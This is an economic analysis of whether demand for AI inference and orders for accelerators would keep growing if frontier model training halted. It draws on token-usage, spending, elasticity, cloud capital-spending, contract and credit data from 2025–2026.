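Google regularly reports how many tokens its models process through its API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to call the models. The rate was 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter* (2025). It rose to 22 billion by the second quarter of 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi*, and to 32 billion by the third, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026). The latest rate is 4.6 times that of a year earlier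 and 45% higher than the previous quarter's.

The number of users grew much more slowly. Google's Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to a billion in the same year, and only 50 million of the new users joined in the final quarter. The app and the API serve different customers, so dividing API tokens by app users would not give tokens per user. But a service with a billion users cannot keep growing by half each year for long. People could still sign up after a halt, but most of the growth in demand would have to come from people and companies that already use AI.

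OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models from different companies, has grown even faster. Walker, its head of insights, reports in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that it processed about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion in late September 2026. The average price per million tokens fell from $0.77 to $0.14, but weekly spending still rose about sixtyfold, from roughly $385,000 to $23 million. Some of that growth comes from developers who used to buy directly from the AI companies. The platform is also small. At the September rate, its customers would spend about $0.3 billion a quarter, less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue.

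### Slow adoption and waiting customers

A company that connects a 2026 model to its invoicing system in 2028 still adds to demand for inference. Many companies have barely started using AI. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses, found that 55.9% of them paid for AI in September 2026. According to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which relays a TechCrunch report on Ramp's data, the median company spends $12 to $15 per employee per month, the top tenth spend $600 to $1,000, and the top 1% spend nearly $10,000. If other companies raised their spending even part of the way towards that of the heaviest users, demand could grow for years without any new model.

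Their spending would have to rise a great deal, however, to change the total much. According to the figures in Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), an article based mostly on Ramp's data, the bottom 99% of companies account for only 20% of spending on the two labs. They would need to spend six times as much to double the total by themselves. If the top 1% cut their spending by a quarter, the rest would have to double theirs to keep the total level.

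Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, doubts that companies in every industry will eventually spend as much as the top 1%. Technology and finance companies have plenty of programming for agents to do, but a medical office or a car dealership may not. He also wrote that adoption seems to be at "the top of the S-curve", the point where growth levels off.

The heaviest users might also be vulnerable to a halt because they depend on investors. Kharazian told TechCrunch that nearly all the spending comes from fast-growing technology companies backed by venture capital. Investors fund many of these companies because they expect AI to keep improving. If a halt made investors more cautious, some customers would have less money for tokens even though the models still worked as well as before.

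In the short run, customers who can't buy as much computing as they want would give demand some support. *There's not enough AI*, by the investor Tunguz, collects company leaders' statements about the second quarter of 2026. Google's Sundar Pichai said his company was still "supply constrained", and Amazon's Andy Jassy expected to fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027. Chips freed by a halt in frontier training would meet some of this unmet demand, but that would raise usage only once, without making it grow the year after.

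### Agents

An AI agent plans a job, uses tools such as a code editor or search engine, checks the results and tries again. Each step uses more tokens. The research firm Gartner estimates that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, according to the anonymous site Mentat.

On OpenRouter, agents overtook people as the main source of tokens in February 2026. By August, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens a day and people used 1.4 trillion. Inc. Russia reports that agents' use had grown 14-fold since February and people's 2.8-fold. OpenRouter classifies each customer's access key as human, agentic or mixed using seven signals, such as how often the model calls tools and the length of pauses between requests. The gap therefore depends partly on how OpenRouter classifies mixed traffic.

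These token counts greatly overstate the computing that agents need. More than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter are cached, so the chips can reuse keys and values from an earlier step. If a cached token takes a tenth as much work as a new one, 100 agent tokens, 85 of them cached, take as much work as 23.5 new ones. Agents would then use five times as many tokens as people but need only about 20% more computing, assuming none of people's tokens were cached. The cache still occupies memory, so a growing number of agents could increase demand for memory even if they need little extra arithmetic.

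A halt in frontier training would affect agents less if today's models could already work unattended and companies hadn't yet set them up to do so. Ramp's economists looked for unattended work by comparing AI use on different days of the week. An agent that ran continuously would do a seventh of its work, about 14%, on Sundays. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sundays accounted for 9.8% of weekly tokens in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is close to Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Employees apparently still start and supervise most of agents' work.

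Two explanations fit that pattern, and they lead to opposite forecasts. If companies supervise agents because current models make too many mistakes, that problem would persist during a halt, and the hours employees have for supervision would limit the growth of agent use. If companies mainly lack suitable software, permissions and habits, they could develop these during a halt and use agents more. Ramp's data don't distinguish between the two explanations. Models might also become more reliable during a halt, since some proposals would let reinforcement learning continue.

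The cost of inference holds back some agents that people already want. SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, launched in August 2026, gives each customer "AI teammates" with their own computers in the cloud. Similarweb estimates that its daily users grew from fewer than 100,000 in early September to more than 600,000 by 26 October. A few days later, Elon Musk wrote that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue". If inference became cheaper during a halt, such a product could become profitable and then gain users without a better model.

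### Buying better answers with more computing

Customers who can't get a better model can often get better results from the one they have by using more tokens. A reasoning model can spend longer on a problem before answering. A user can also run the same task several times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

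1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt at a task has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% with two attempts, 87% with four and 98% with eight. For some work, using eight times as much computing could partly replace a new model.

Repeated attempts at a problem help only if the customer can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. A programmer can run tests on eight versions of a function, but a lawyer would have to read eight drafts of a contract. The attempts are also never fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will probably misunderstand it again. A halt would make customers more willing to pay for repeated attempts, since they could no longer wait a few months for a better model.

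### What a cheaper token does to spending

Economists measure the response to a price with elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of a token falls by a fraction d and the elasticity is e, use grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − d))^e.

If token prices fall by 60%, customers must use at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many tokens for total spending not to fall. This requires a price elasticity of demand of at least 1. If elasticity is above 1, total spending rises as tokens get cheaper. People in the AI industry call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

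From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenRouter customers could buy two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices, which brought the total discount to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, more than the 2.5-fold and tenfold increases needed to offset the discounts. Use of the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched on the same day but wasn't discounted, rose only 11%, so price probably explains most of the difference.

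But about three-quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. OpenAI's volume on the platform nearly doubled while its share rose by a factor of 1.75, so total use of the platform grew by no more than about 15%. When a developer switches from Claude to Terra, OpenAI needs more chips and Anthropic needs fewer.

Academic estimates have a similar problem. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared companies that sell the same open-weight model on OpenRouter at different prices and found an elasticity of 1.11. Much of that response is customers choosing the cheaper supplier, so they concluded that market-wide elasticity was lower and that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run. Lisk (2026) estimated an average of 0.78 for groups of models on the same platform. Both results come from short-run changes,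 but a company may need a year to redesign its work around cheaper tokens. Demirer and colleagues accept that use may respond much more strongly over that period.

### Cheaper to provide, or only cheaper to buy

The price of a token can fall because producing it takes fewer chips or because the seller accepts less profit. Suppose the price falls 60% and customers use 2.5 times as many tokens. The seller needs the same number of chips as before if the cut came entirely from efficiency, but 2.5 times as many if it came entirely from the seller's margin.

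The table applies this to several elasticities. The last, 1.2, is OpenRouter's recent figure, which 聯合新聞網's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026) takes from a MarketWatch report.

| Elasticity | Tokens used after a 60% price cut | Total spending | Chips needed, if each token takes 60% less computing | Chips needed, if only the margin falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78, Lisk | × 2.0 | × 0.8 | × 0.8 | × 2.0 |
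| 1.0, break-even | × 2.5 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | × 2.5 |
| 1.11, Demirer and colleagues | × 2.8 | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | × 2.8 |
| 1.2, OpenRouter in late 2026 | × 3.0 | × 1.2 | × 1.2 | × 3.0 |

OpenAI attributed its July list-price cuts to efficiency. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to find calculations that its GPUs could do in advance, skip or do in parallel (Willison, 2026). Cheap Chinese open-weight models were also putting pressure on OpenAI to justify its prices (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). The extra half-price offer on OpenRouter presumably reduced somebody's profit. If only Terra's 20% list-price cut reflected efficiency, 5.6 times as many tokens would have needed about 4.5 times as many chips. If the full 60% reduction, including the OpenRouter offer, reflected efficiency, they would have needed about 2.2 times as many.

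The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. At Vercel, another company that routes developers' requests, open-weight models rose from 13% of tokens in April 2026 to 56% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. They accounted for only 14% of spending, so an average open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one. Some of the difference arises because many open-weight models are small and need fewer chips. The rest reflects the larger profits of companies that keep their models closed. Demirer and colleagues found open models 87% cheaper than closed ones with similar benchmark scores.

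A halt would intensify this competition. The best closed models would stop improving, while developers of open models could keep catching up until their own models reached the threshold. Customers would then have less reason to pay extra for closed models, and could end up using more chips while paying the AI companies less.

### The slowdown in spending in autumn 2026

In July, Ramp (2026) launched a tool for controlling token spending, which had risen 20.7-fold among its customers in about a year. Their spending rose another 42% that month, but only 1.5% across August and September combined. In October it rose 1.65% from September, while the average price per million tokens fell by 21%, so the number of tokens must have risen by about 29%.

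Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, concluded that "Jevons paradox broke". The October figures support him if he means that cheaper tokens no longer bring in much more money, but they don't show that demand for chips had stopped growing. These customers needed about 2% more computing in October if the 21% price fall came entirely from efficiency and smaller models, and about 29% more if it came entirely from lower margins.

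The slowdown may also have been brief. In the week to 15 November, spending was 12% higher than a month earlier and token use was 27% higher. The heaviest 1% of users cut their spending per employee in August, but it reached a record $10,199 in October. The growth rate depends heavily on the dates chosen: UA.News reports 8.9% from 23 September to 23 October, compared with 1.65% between the calendar months. Ramp's figures cover only American businesses, not consumers.

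NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reported in June that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta had begun to manage their AI bills by capping employees' use or moving them to cheaper models. A third of the businesses that used Ramp's tool found work that a cheaper model could do equally well. Such savings reduce spending once, when a company first looks for waste, and are a poor guide to how fast its use will grow afterwards.

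OpenRouter's data show a similar change on a larger scale. During 2026, up to late November, token use on the platform rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold. Its elasticity figure fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 in the fourth. A figure above 1 means that spending was still rising as prices fell. The figure probably includes growth unrelated to price, such as new customers, so it likely overstates the effect of a price cut alone.

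Anthropic's revenue growth slowed as well. *Understanding AI* (2026) reports revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. The first two figures match the company's prospectus, but the third comes from media reports. Quarterly growth fell from 147% to 45%, although four quarters at 45% would still multiply revenue by 4.4. *Understanding AI* considers both the possibility that revenue will keep growing exponentially and the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation.

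Lower prices and competition are other possible explanations. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from metered use, so lower prices reduce it directly. If average prices had fallen by 30% in the third quarter, a 45% rise in revenue would have meant selling twice as many tokens. But Anthropic cut the prices of some models only in September, too late to affect most of the quarter. Competition may explain more. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by over 70% in the same quarter, while Ramp's customers spent 13% less on Anthropic's tokens in September. Serving customers who moved to OpenAI still required chips.

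Even the rapid revenue growth in the spring is weak evidence about demand for chips, because Anthropic's revenue had been rising much faster than its spending on serving customers. A slowdown in revenue also may not bring an equal slowdown in computing.

### How much customers depend on new models

Glyman suspects that models are already good enough for much of what businesses want. In an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), he compares a model's ability to IQ. If accounting requires 120, as it might, then an improvement from 90 to 115 is worth a lot and one from 120 to 150 is worth almost nothing. A halt in frontier training would not reduce demand for inference for such work, but that demand would stop growing once companies had automated the work. Glyman thinks new families of models might restart the growth in spending.

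New releases attract customers quickly. Two days after Vercel added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models there, even though it costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, Pichai said that developers' use of Gemini 4 Argon grew three and a half times faster in its first week than use of Gemini 3 had, despite limited capacity. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) found that users who switch to a model because it can do something new tend not to switch back.

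Google's release of Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November produced the most striking recent shift in spending. Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's users then spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. A month earlier, Google had received about a quarter of their combined spending on the two companies. The comparison rests on a single Sunday, when businesses use AI least. Neon is also 25% cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5, so its price may have mattered as much as its abilities. Among large companies that buy access to models, Anthropic still had 55% of spending and Google 9%, according to the investment firm Menlo Ventures.

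Demirer and colleagues compared total token use on OpenRouter with the dates of major model releases in 2025 and found almost no jumps above the existing trend. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception. Use of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly one for one. If releases mainly move customers between models, demand could keep growing without them for some time. But this method can detect only sudden effects. If each release slowly made new tasks possible, several together could have produced the upward trend itself, and a halt in frontier training would eventually flatten it.

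The same study has better evidence about how long demand might last. Over 2025, the price of any given level of ability fell steeply, but the average price paid per token hardly changed because customers kept moving to better models. The model that produced the median token scored 0.30 on a benchmark index at the start of the year and 0.44 at the end. By then, 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best available model scored above 0.7.

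Most customers were therefore some way behind the frontier and could have kept switching to better models after it stopped advancing. At the 2025 rate of 0.14 a year, the median would have taken almost two years to reach 0.7. The gap may have been different in late 2026, when cheap open-weight models had a much larger share. Programmers use models closest to the frontier, so they would run out of better models first, and they are among the customers who spend the most.

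### A two-year halt

Three cases show how these factors might combine. All assume that computing per token falls by 40% a year through better software, newer chips, caching and smaller models. The first four columns give each factor's annual change, and the last two give the computing that inference would need compared with the start of the halt.

| Case | Users | Tasks per user | Tokens per task | Computing per token | Computing needed after one year | After two years |
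|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | × 1.3 | × 1.6 | × 2.4 | × 0.6 | × 3.0 | × 9.0 |
| Slow | × 1.2 | × 1.3 | × 1.6 | × 0.6 | × 1.5 | × 2.2 |
| Flat | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | × 1.4 | × 0.6 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |

In the fast case, token use grows fivefold a year, slightly faster than it grew on Google's API in the year to autumn 2026. That would require existing models to prove reliable enough to work unattended, and companies outside technology and finance to start using them heavily. In the slow case, token use grows 2.5-fold a year. Goldman Sachs forecasts a 24-fold increase by 2030, NDTV Profit reported in June 2026. That is about 2.2-fold a year if the bank counts from 2026, and the forecast presumably assumes that models keep improving.

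Growth might well start near the fast case and then slow. In the first year, chips freed from training would go to waiting customers, and companies would still be learning to use the models released just before the halt. By the second year, the heaviest users would have done most of what those models allow. If demand grew by a factor of 3.0 in the first year and 1.5 in the second, inference would need 4.5 times as much computing as at the start.

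The amount of computing needed per token is the least certain assumption. If it fell by 70% a year instead of 40%, the fivefold growth in tokens in the fast case would increase the need for computing by only 50% a year. That could happen if most of the extra tokens were cached. In the flat case, customers would use almost three times as many tokens after two years, but the companies serving them would need hardly any more computing.

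## Would hyperscalers keep ordering accelerators?

Cloud companies order accelerators long before anyone uses them, so inference demand affects their orders only through forecasts, contracts and the money they can raise. If only frontier training stopped, hyperscalers could afford to keep ordering accelerators, though probably fewer than they now plan. Neoclouds and AI laboratories might cut back sooner, because their lenders could lose confidence even while customers were using as much inference as before.

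### Reasons to buy a chip

A cloud company buys an accelerator if it expects the chip to earn more over its working life than it costs to buy, finance and run. That expectation is safest when customers are already waiting. According to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, cloud companies were using all the Nvidia computing they had. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. A halt would end demand from customers training frontier models but leave demand from those running existing ones.

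Hyperscalers make other purchases to fulfill contracts for future use. Nvidia puts the cloud industry's backlog of services contracted but not yet delivered at more than $2 trillion. A halt to frontier training would not by itself cancel these contracts, though some customers are laboratories that wanted the capacity for training.

Hyperscalers also buy chips for their own products, such as Google's search engine and Meta's recommender systems, which a training-only halt would allow to continue. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would still want enough capacity to stop customers going to a competitor. Google and Meta are also racing AI labs to train the best model, but a halt that set the same threshold for everyone would end that race once they reached it.

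A halt would most directly remove the hope of more capable models. That hope attracts the investors who fund many heavy users of inference, and their money already pays for some of today's computing. Nvidia says venture capitalists put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that about 70% of such money is spent on computing.

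### Luria's and Ives's predictions

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thinks hyperscalers would stop building data centres, according to *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). He argues that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building to meet demand as long as AI improves exponentially, but that if progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and "just digest what they have". They would still earn money from their existing chips, so their profits could rise while capital spending fell. Companies such as Nvidia and CoreWeave would suffer most. Luria compares this with Amazon's cash flow after the pandemic, which surged when the company cut back warehouse construction but kept using the warehouses it had already built.

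Alphabet's accounts suggest that the temptation to cut capital spending would be strong. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capital spending, so Alphabet's operations must have brought in about $42.3 billion, or 82% of its capital spending. If it had spent half as much and earned the same revenue, it would have had $16.6 billion left over.

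The warehouse comparison is weaker in other respects. A company can rely on its existing capacity only if that capacity meets its customers' demand, and in 2026 cloud providers had none to spare. A halt would free some chips, but once customers were using all of them, a hyperscaler that still refused to order more would have to turn customers away, and a rival could serve them. Luria's prediction therefore requires all the large buyers to stop ordering at about the same time. They might do so without any agreement if the freed chips pushed rental prices too low to cover the cost of new ones.

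Chips also become outdated faster than warehouses. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as much output per megawatt as its predecessor. Nvidia sells the chips, so that figure may be too high. But even a threefold gain would give a hyperscaler that couldn't get more electricity a reason to replace its old chips, so it could keep ordering accelerators after it stopped putting up buildings.

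The technology analyst Dan Ives argues that a slowdown need not reduce spending. He wrote in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, software companies, Meta and other model developers can use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing down, and the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had just raised another $5 billion.

Ives has a good point about a voluntary pause by the two leaders, but under a common threshold the followers would also have to stop when they reached it. Chinese spending would also do little for Nvidia's direct sales. Customers based in China accounted for less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, and its forecasts include no data-centre computing revenue from China. Even allowing for rented and smuggled chips, a spending race in China would mostly help Chinese chipmakers.

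Luria and Ives are partly discussing different events. Luria describes what buyers would do if every company's models stopped improving, while Ives describes what they would do if only two companies' models stopped improving.

### Spending plans after September

The hyperscalers did not cut their plans after September's calls for slower development, although chipmakers' shares fell. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signalled in late October that they would keep spending on data centres and chips, TechCentral.ie reports. Analysts expected the three companies and Meta to invest a combined total of more than $700 billion in 2026. Alphabet kept its own 2026 forecast at $195 billion to $205 billion and expected a significant increase in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

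In August, Nvidia said it expected the five largest hyperscalers to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Amazon's cloud division plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by about the middle of 2028.

These plans suggest that talk of a slowdown is not enough to stop orders. They don't test Luria's prediction, because no halt took place. Luria said in September that the laboratories had announced no moratorium on training and were "not actually slowing down".

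The backlog protects chip orders less than its size suggests. The five hyperscalers' expected investment in 2026 and 2027 totals $2.1 trillion, about as much as the whole backlog. But customers will pay the backlog over many years, and the money also has to cover electricity, staff and profit. Some of it is for ordinary cloud services and for the use of chips that are already running. Much of the equipment planned for 2027 must therefore be for the hyperscalers' own products or for customers who have yet to sign, and those plans are the easiest to cut.

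Hyperscalers have long commitments of their own. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion in commitments stretching past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate, though some of the money may be for things other than chips and data centres. Alphabet could not stop spending as abruptly as Luria's account implies, but it could stop making new commitments.

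### Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts

Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses that much. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes one example. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036. If M is the minimum and S is what Anthropic actually spends on services, it owes a final payment of

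max(0, M − S).

If Anthropic used only $70 billion of services, it would owe Amazon another $40 billion.

Anthropic's several large contracts differ in how firmly they bind the company. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus, gives the terms for six suppliers.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
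| Broadcom, equipment leases | About $161.2 billion | – | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No; it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
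| AMD | More than $20 billion expected | – | Not reported |

The six amounts total $518 billion. The first four total $413.7 billion, which matches the draft's statement that about 80% of the total is non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

The xAI contract shows that companies may be committed to much less than a deal's headline figure. Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX, xAI's parent company, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Three years at that rate would cost $45 billion. But either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion. If a halt left Anthropic with too many chips, it would probably give up this capacity first, and SpaceX would have to find another use for it.

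Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $475 billion to about $900 billion because they count different things. Anthropic redacted the total in its first public prospectus, filed on 26 October (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026), so journalists added up the separate agreements themselves. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), relaying another Fortune article, gives a total of $542–567 billion, made up of $417 billion of agreements and $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031.

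The highest of these estimates, $807 billion from MarketWatch, includes optional spending by Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's estimate of roughly $800 billion probably does too. New deals also raised the totals after the confidential draft. The SpaceX agreements grew to as much as $120.5 billion, and the contract with Nscale, for up to $44.6 billion, was not among the original six.

Anthropic then disclosed in an amended prospectus that it has committed $895.4 billion to data centres through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). The $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments reported elsewhere presumably includes a little other spending.

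The 80% share applies only to the $518 billion. Even if Anthropic could cancel everything it added later, the $413.7 billion it can't cancel would still be 46% of the newest total. The actual share is probably higher, because some of the additions are equipment leases, which are hard to cancel.

### Why a binding contract may not save a chip order

Contracts would delay a fall in orders because suppliers have to be ready to deliver. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that even when a customer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, the supplier still has to build or buy that capacity and bear the risk that it costs more than expected. Amazon might therefore keep installing chips for Anthropic well after a halt began.

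But Amazon had already included those chips in its plans, so honouring the contract would create no additional orders. Once the promised capacity was running, Amazon would need only replacements unless somebody signed a new contract. The minimum is also set in dollars rather than chips, and averages $11 billion a year. Unless the contract sets yearly targets, Anthropic could spend less during a halt and more afterwards.

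Anthropic would meanwhile have a good reason to use all the computing it had to pay for, because use up to the minimum would not raise its total bill. It could sell inference at very low prices to fill the machines, which would keep existing chips in use but make it harder for other companies to earn a return on new ones.

Two companies can renegotiate a contract even if neither can cancel it alone. Suppose a laboratory owes a cloud company $10 billion for capacity it no longer wants, and the cloud company would have to spend $7 billion to provide it, leaving a profit of $3 billion. If the cloud company instead accepts $5 billion to release the laboratory, it makes $2 billion more, the laboratory saves $5 billion, and the chipmaker loses the order. Any payment between $3 billion and $10 billion would leave both sides better off. They would have no reason to make this deal if the cloud company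 had already bought the chips, or if other customers would pay enough for the capacity.

### Buyers with cash and buyers with lenders

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products, Tom's Hardware reports. Neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion. In the previous quarter the two groups bought $49 billion and $40 billion. The second group's share fell from 45.3% to 44.1%, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). The division is imprecise because hyperscalers rent some capacity from neoclouds, and laboratories have begun to build their own data centres.

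Hyperscalers pay for most of their chips with profits from their other businesses. Advertising brought in $96.3 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter, and most of that would continue during a halt. Even so, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion that quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Christopher Low of FHN Financial told AFP that Amazon would also need to borrow more to pay for its data centres. If lenders became reluctant, a company in Alphabet's position could still invest about four-fifths as much from its own cash.

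Neoclouds have no comparable business to fall back on. Nvidia expects them to have 8 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier, and they are paying for much of this growth with debt. Lenders usually want one reliable customer to have rented a whole data centre for years ahead. Many neoclouds would rather rent to a variety of customers, so Nvidia reassures lenders by guaranteeing some neoclouds a minimum revenue on part of their capacity. Nvidia takes a share of the revenue above that minimum.

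The laboratories also need this kind of help. Nvidia says they are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit ratings can support. It has invested nearly $50 billion in them and arranged partnerships with six investment firms to raise more than $500 billion from other sources. At the end of October, Nvidia's guarantees exposed it to losses of up to $118 billion, including $105 billion for a single data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use under 20-year leases.

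Anthropic's finances show why lenders want guarantees. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year. Most of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and at the end of June they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could survive a bad year, but it could not keep paying for all that capacity indefinitely unless revenue grew.

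### How lenders could cut orders before customers do

A lender to a neocloud needs to know whether the neocloud's customers will keep paying and how much its chips would sell for if they stopped. A halt to frontier training would immediately make both less certain, even if the number of people using existing models didn't change. Investors would lower their forecasts for the laboratories, which rent much of the neoclouds' capacity, and chips no longer needed for training would reduce the resale value of every other chip.

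Suppose a neocloud borrows $40,000 to buy an accelerator and the equipment around it. If it repays the loan in equal yearly instalments, each one is

A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where P is the amount borrowed, r the interest rate and n the number of years. Over five years it pays about $10,000 a year at 8% interest and about $12,800 at 18%. It would have to charge 28% more rent to cover the loan, just as the freed chips were pushing rents down.

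Lenders might also finance a smaller share of the equipment's price. A neocloud with $10 billion of its own can buy $50 billion of equipment if lenders finance 80% of the price, but only $20 billion if they finance half. Its orders would fall by 60% even if it could rent out every chip.

Credit was already under strain in November 2026, without any halt to frontier training. On 25 November the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. This is the return buyers of its existing bonds demanded, but CoreWeave may be able to borrow more cheaply against a particular customer's contract. The cost of insuring against a default also reached record levels for CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and even Alphabet. Investors had worried about neoclouds' debts since October, and the Democrats' victory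 in the midterm elections added the prospect of tougher AI regulation. Only eight days earlier, Nvidia had reported record sales and more demand than it could meet, so credit can tighten while demand for chips is still strong.

Nvidia's sales don't yet show whether tighter credit has reduced orders. Tunguz links the neoclouds' smaller share to stricter financing from Nvidia. Nvidia had said in August that neoclouds and businesses would provide most of the next quarter's growth, but hyperscalers provided more of it, which fits his explanation. But sales to neoclouds and businesses still grew by 18%, and early deliveries of Vera Rubin to hyperscalers could explain the difference equally well. The quarter also ended before the worst of the credit strain.

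If cautious lenders cut their funding to neoclouds, Nvidia might not make up the difference. Colette Kress, who briefly led Nvidia in November, said it would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Its commitments to them had fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion in a quarter. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) reports that Nvidia will concentrate its support on sites, electricity connections and buildings. Nvidia can also reduce or drop some of its existing commitments if neoclouds don't raise the rest of the money and install the equipment in time, as IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* explains. A neocloud that lost its lenders could therefore lose Nvidia's support as well.

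Suppliers' guarantees would protect lenders from only part of their losses. In one $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and what the equipment sells for. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion.

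The sale price could be low in a halt because other companies would also have spare chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia argues that its risk is limited because other customers can use its chips. That argument is much stronger if one laboratory fails than if every laboratory needs less capacity at once.

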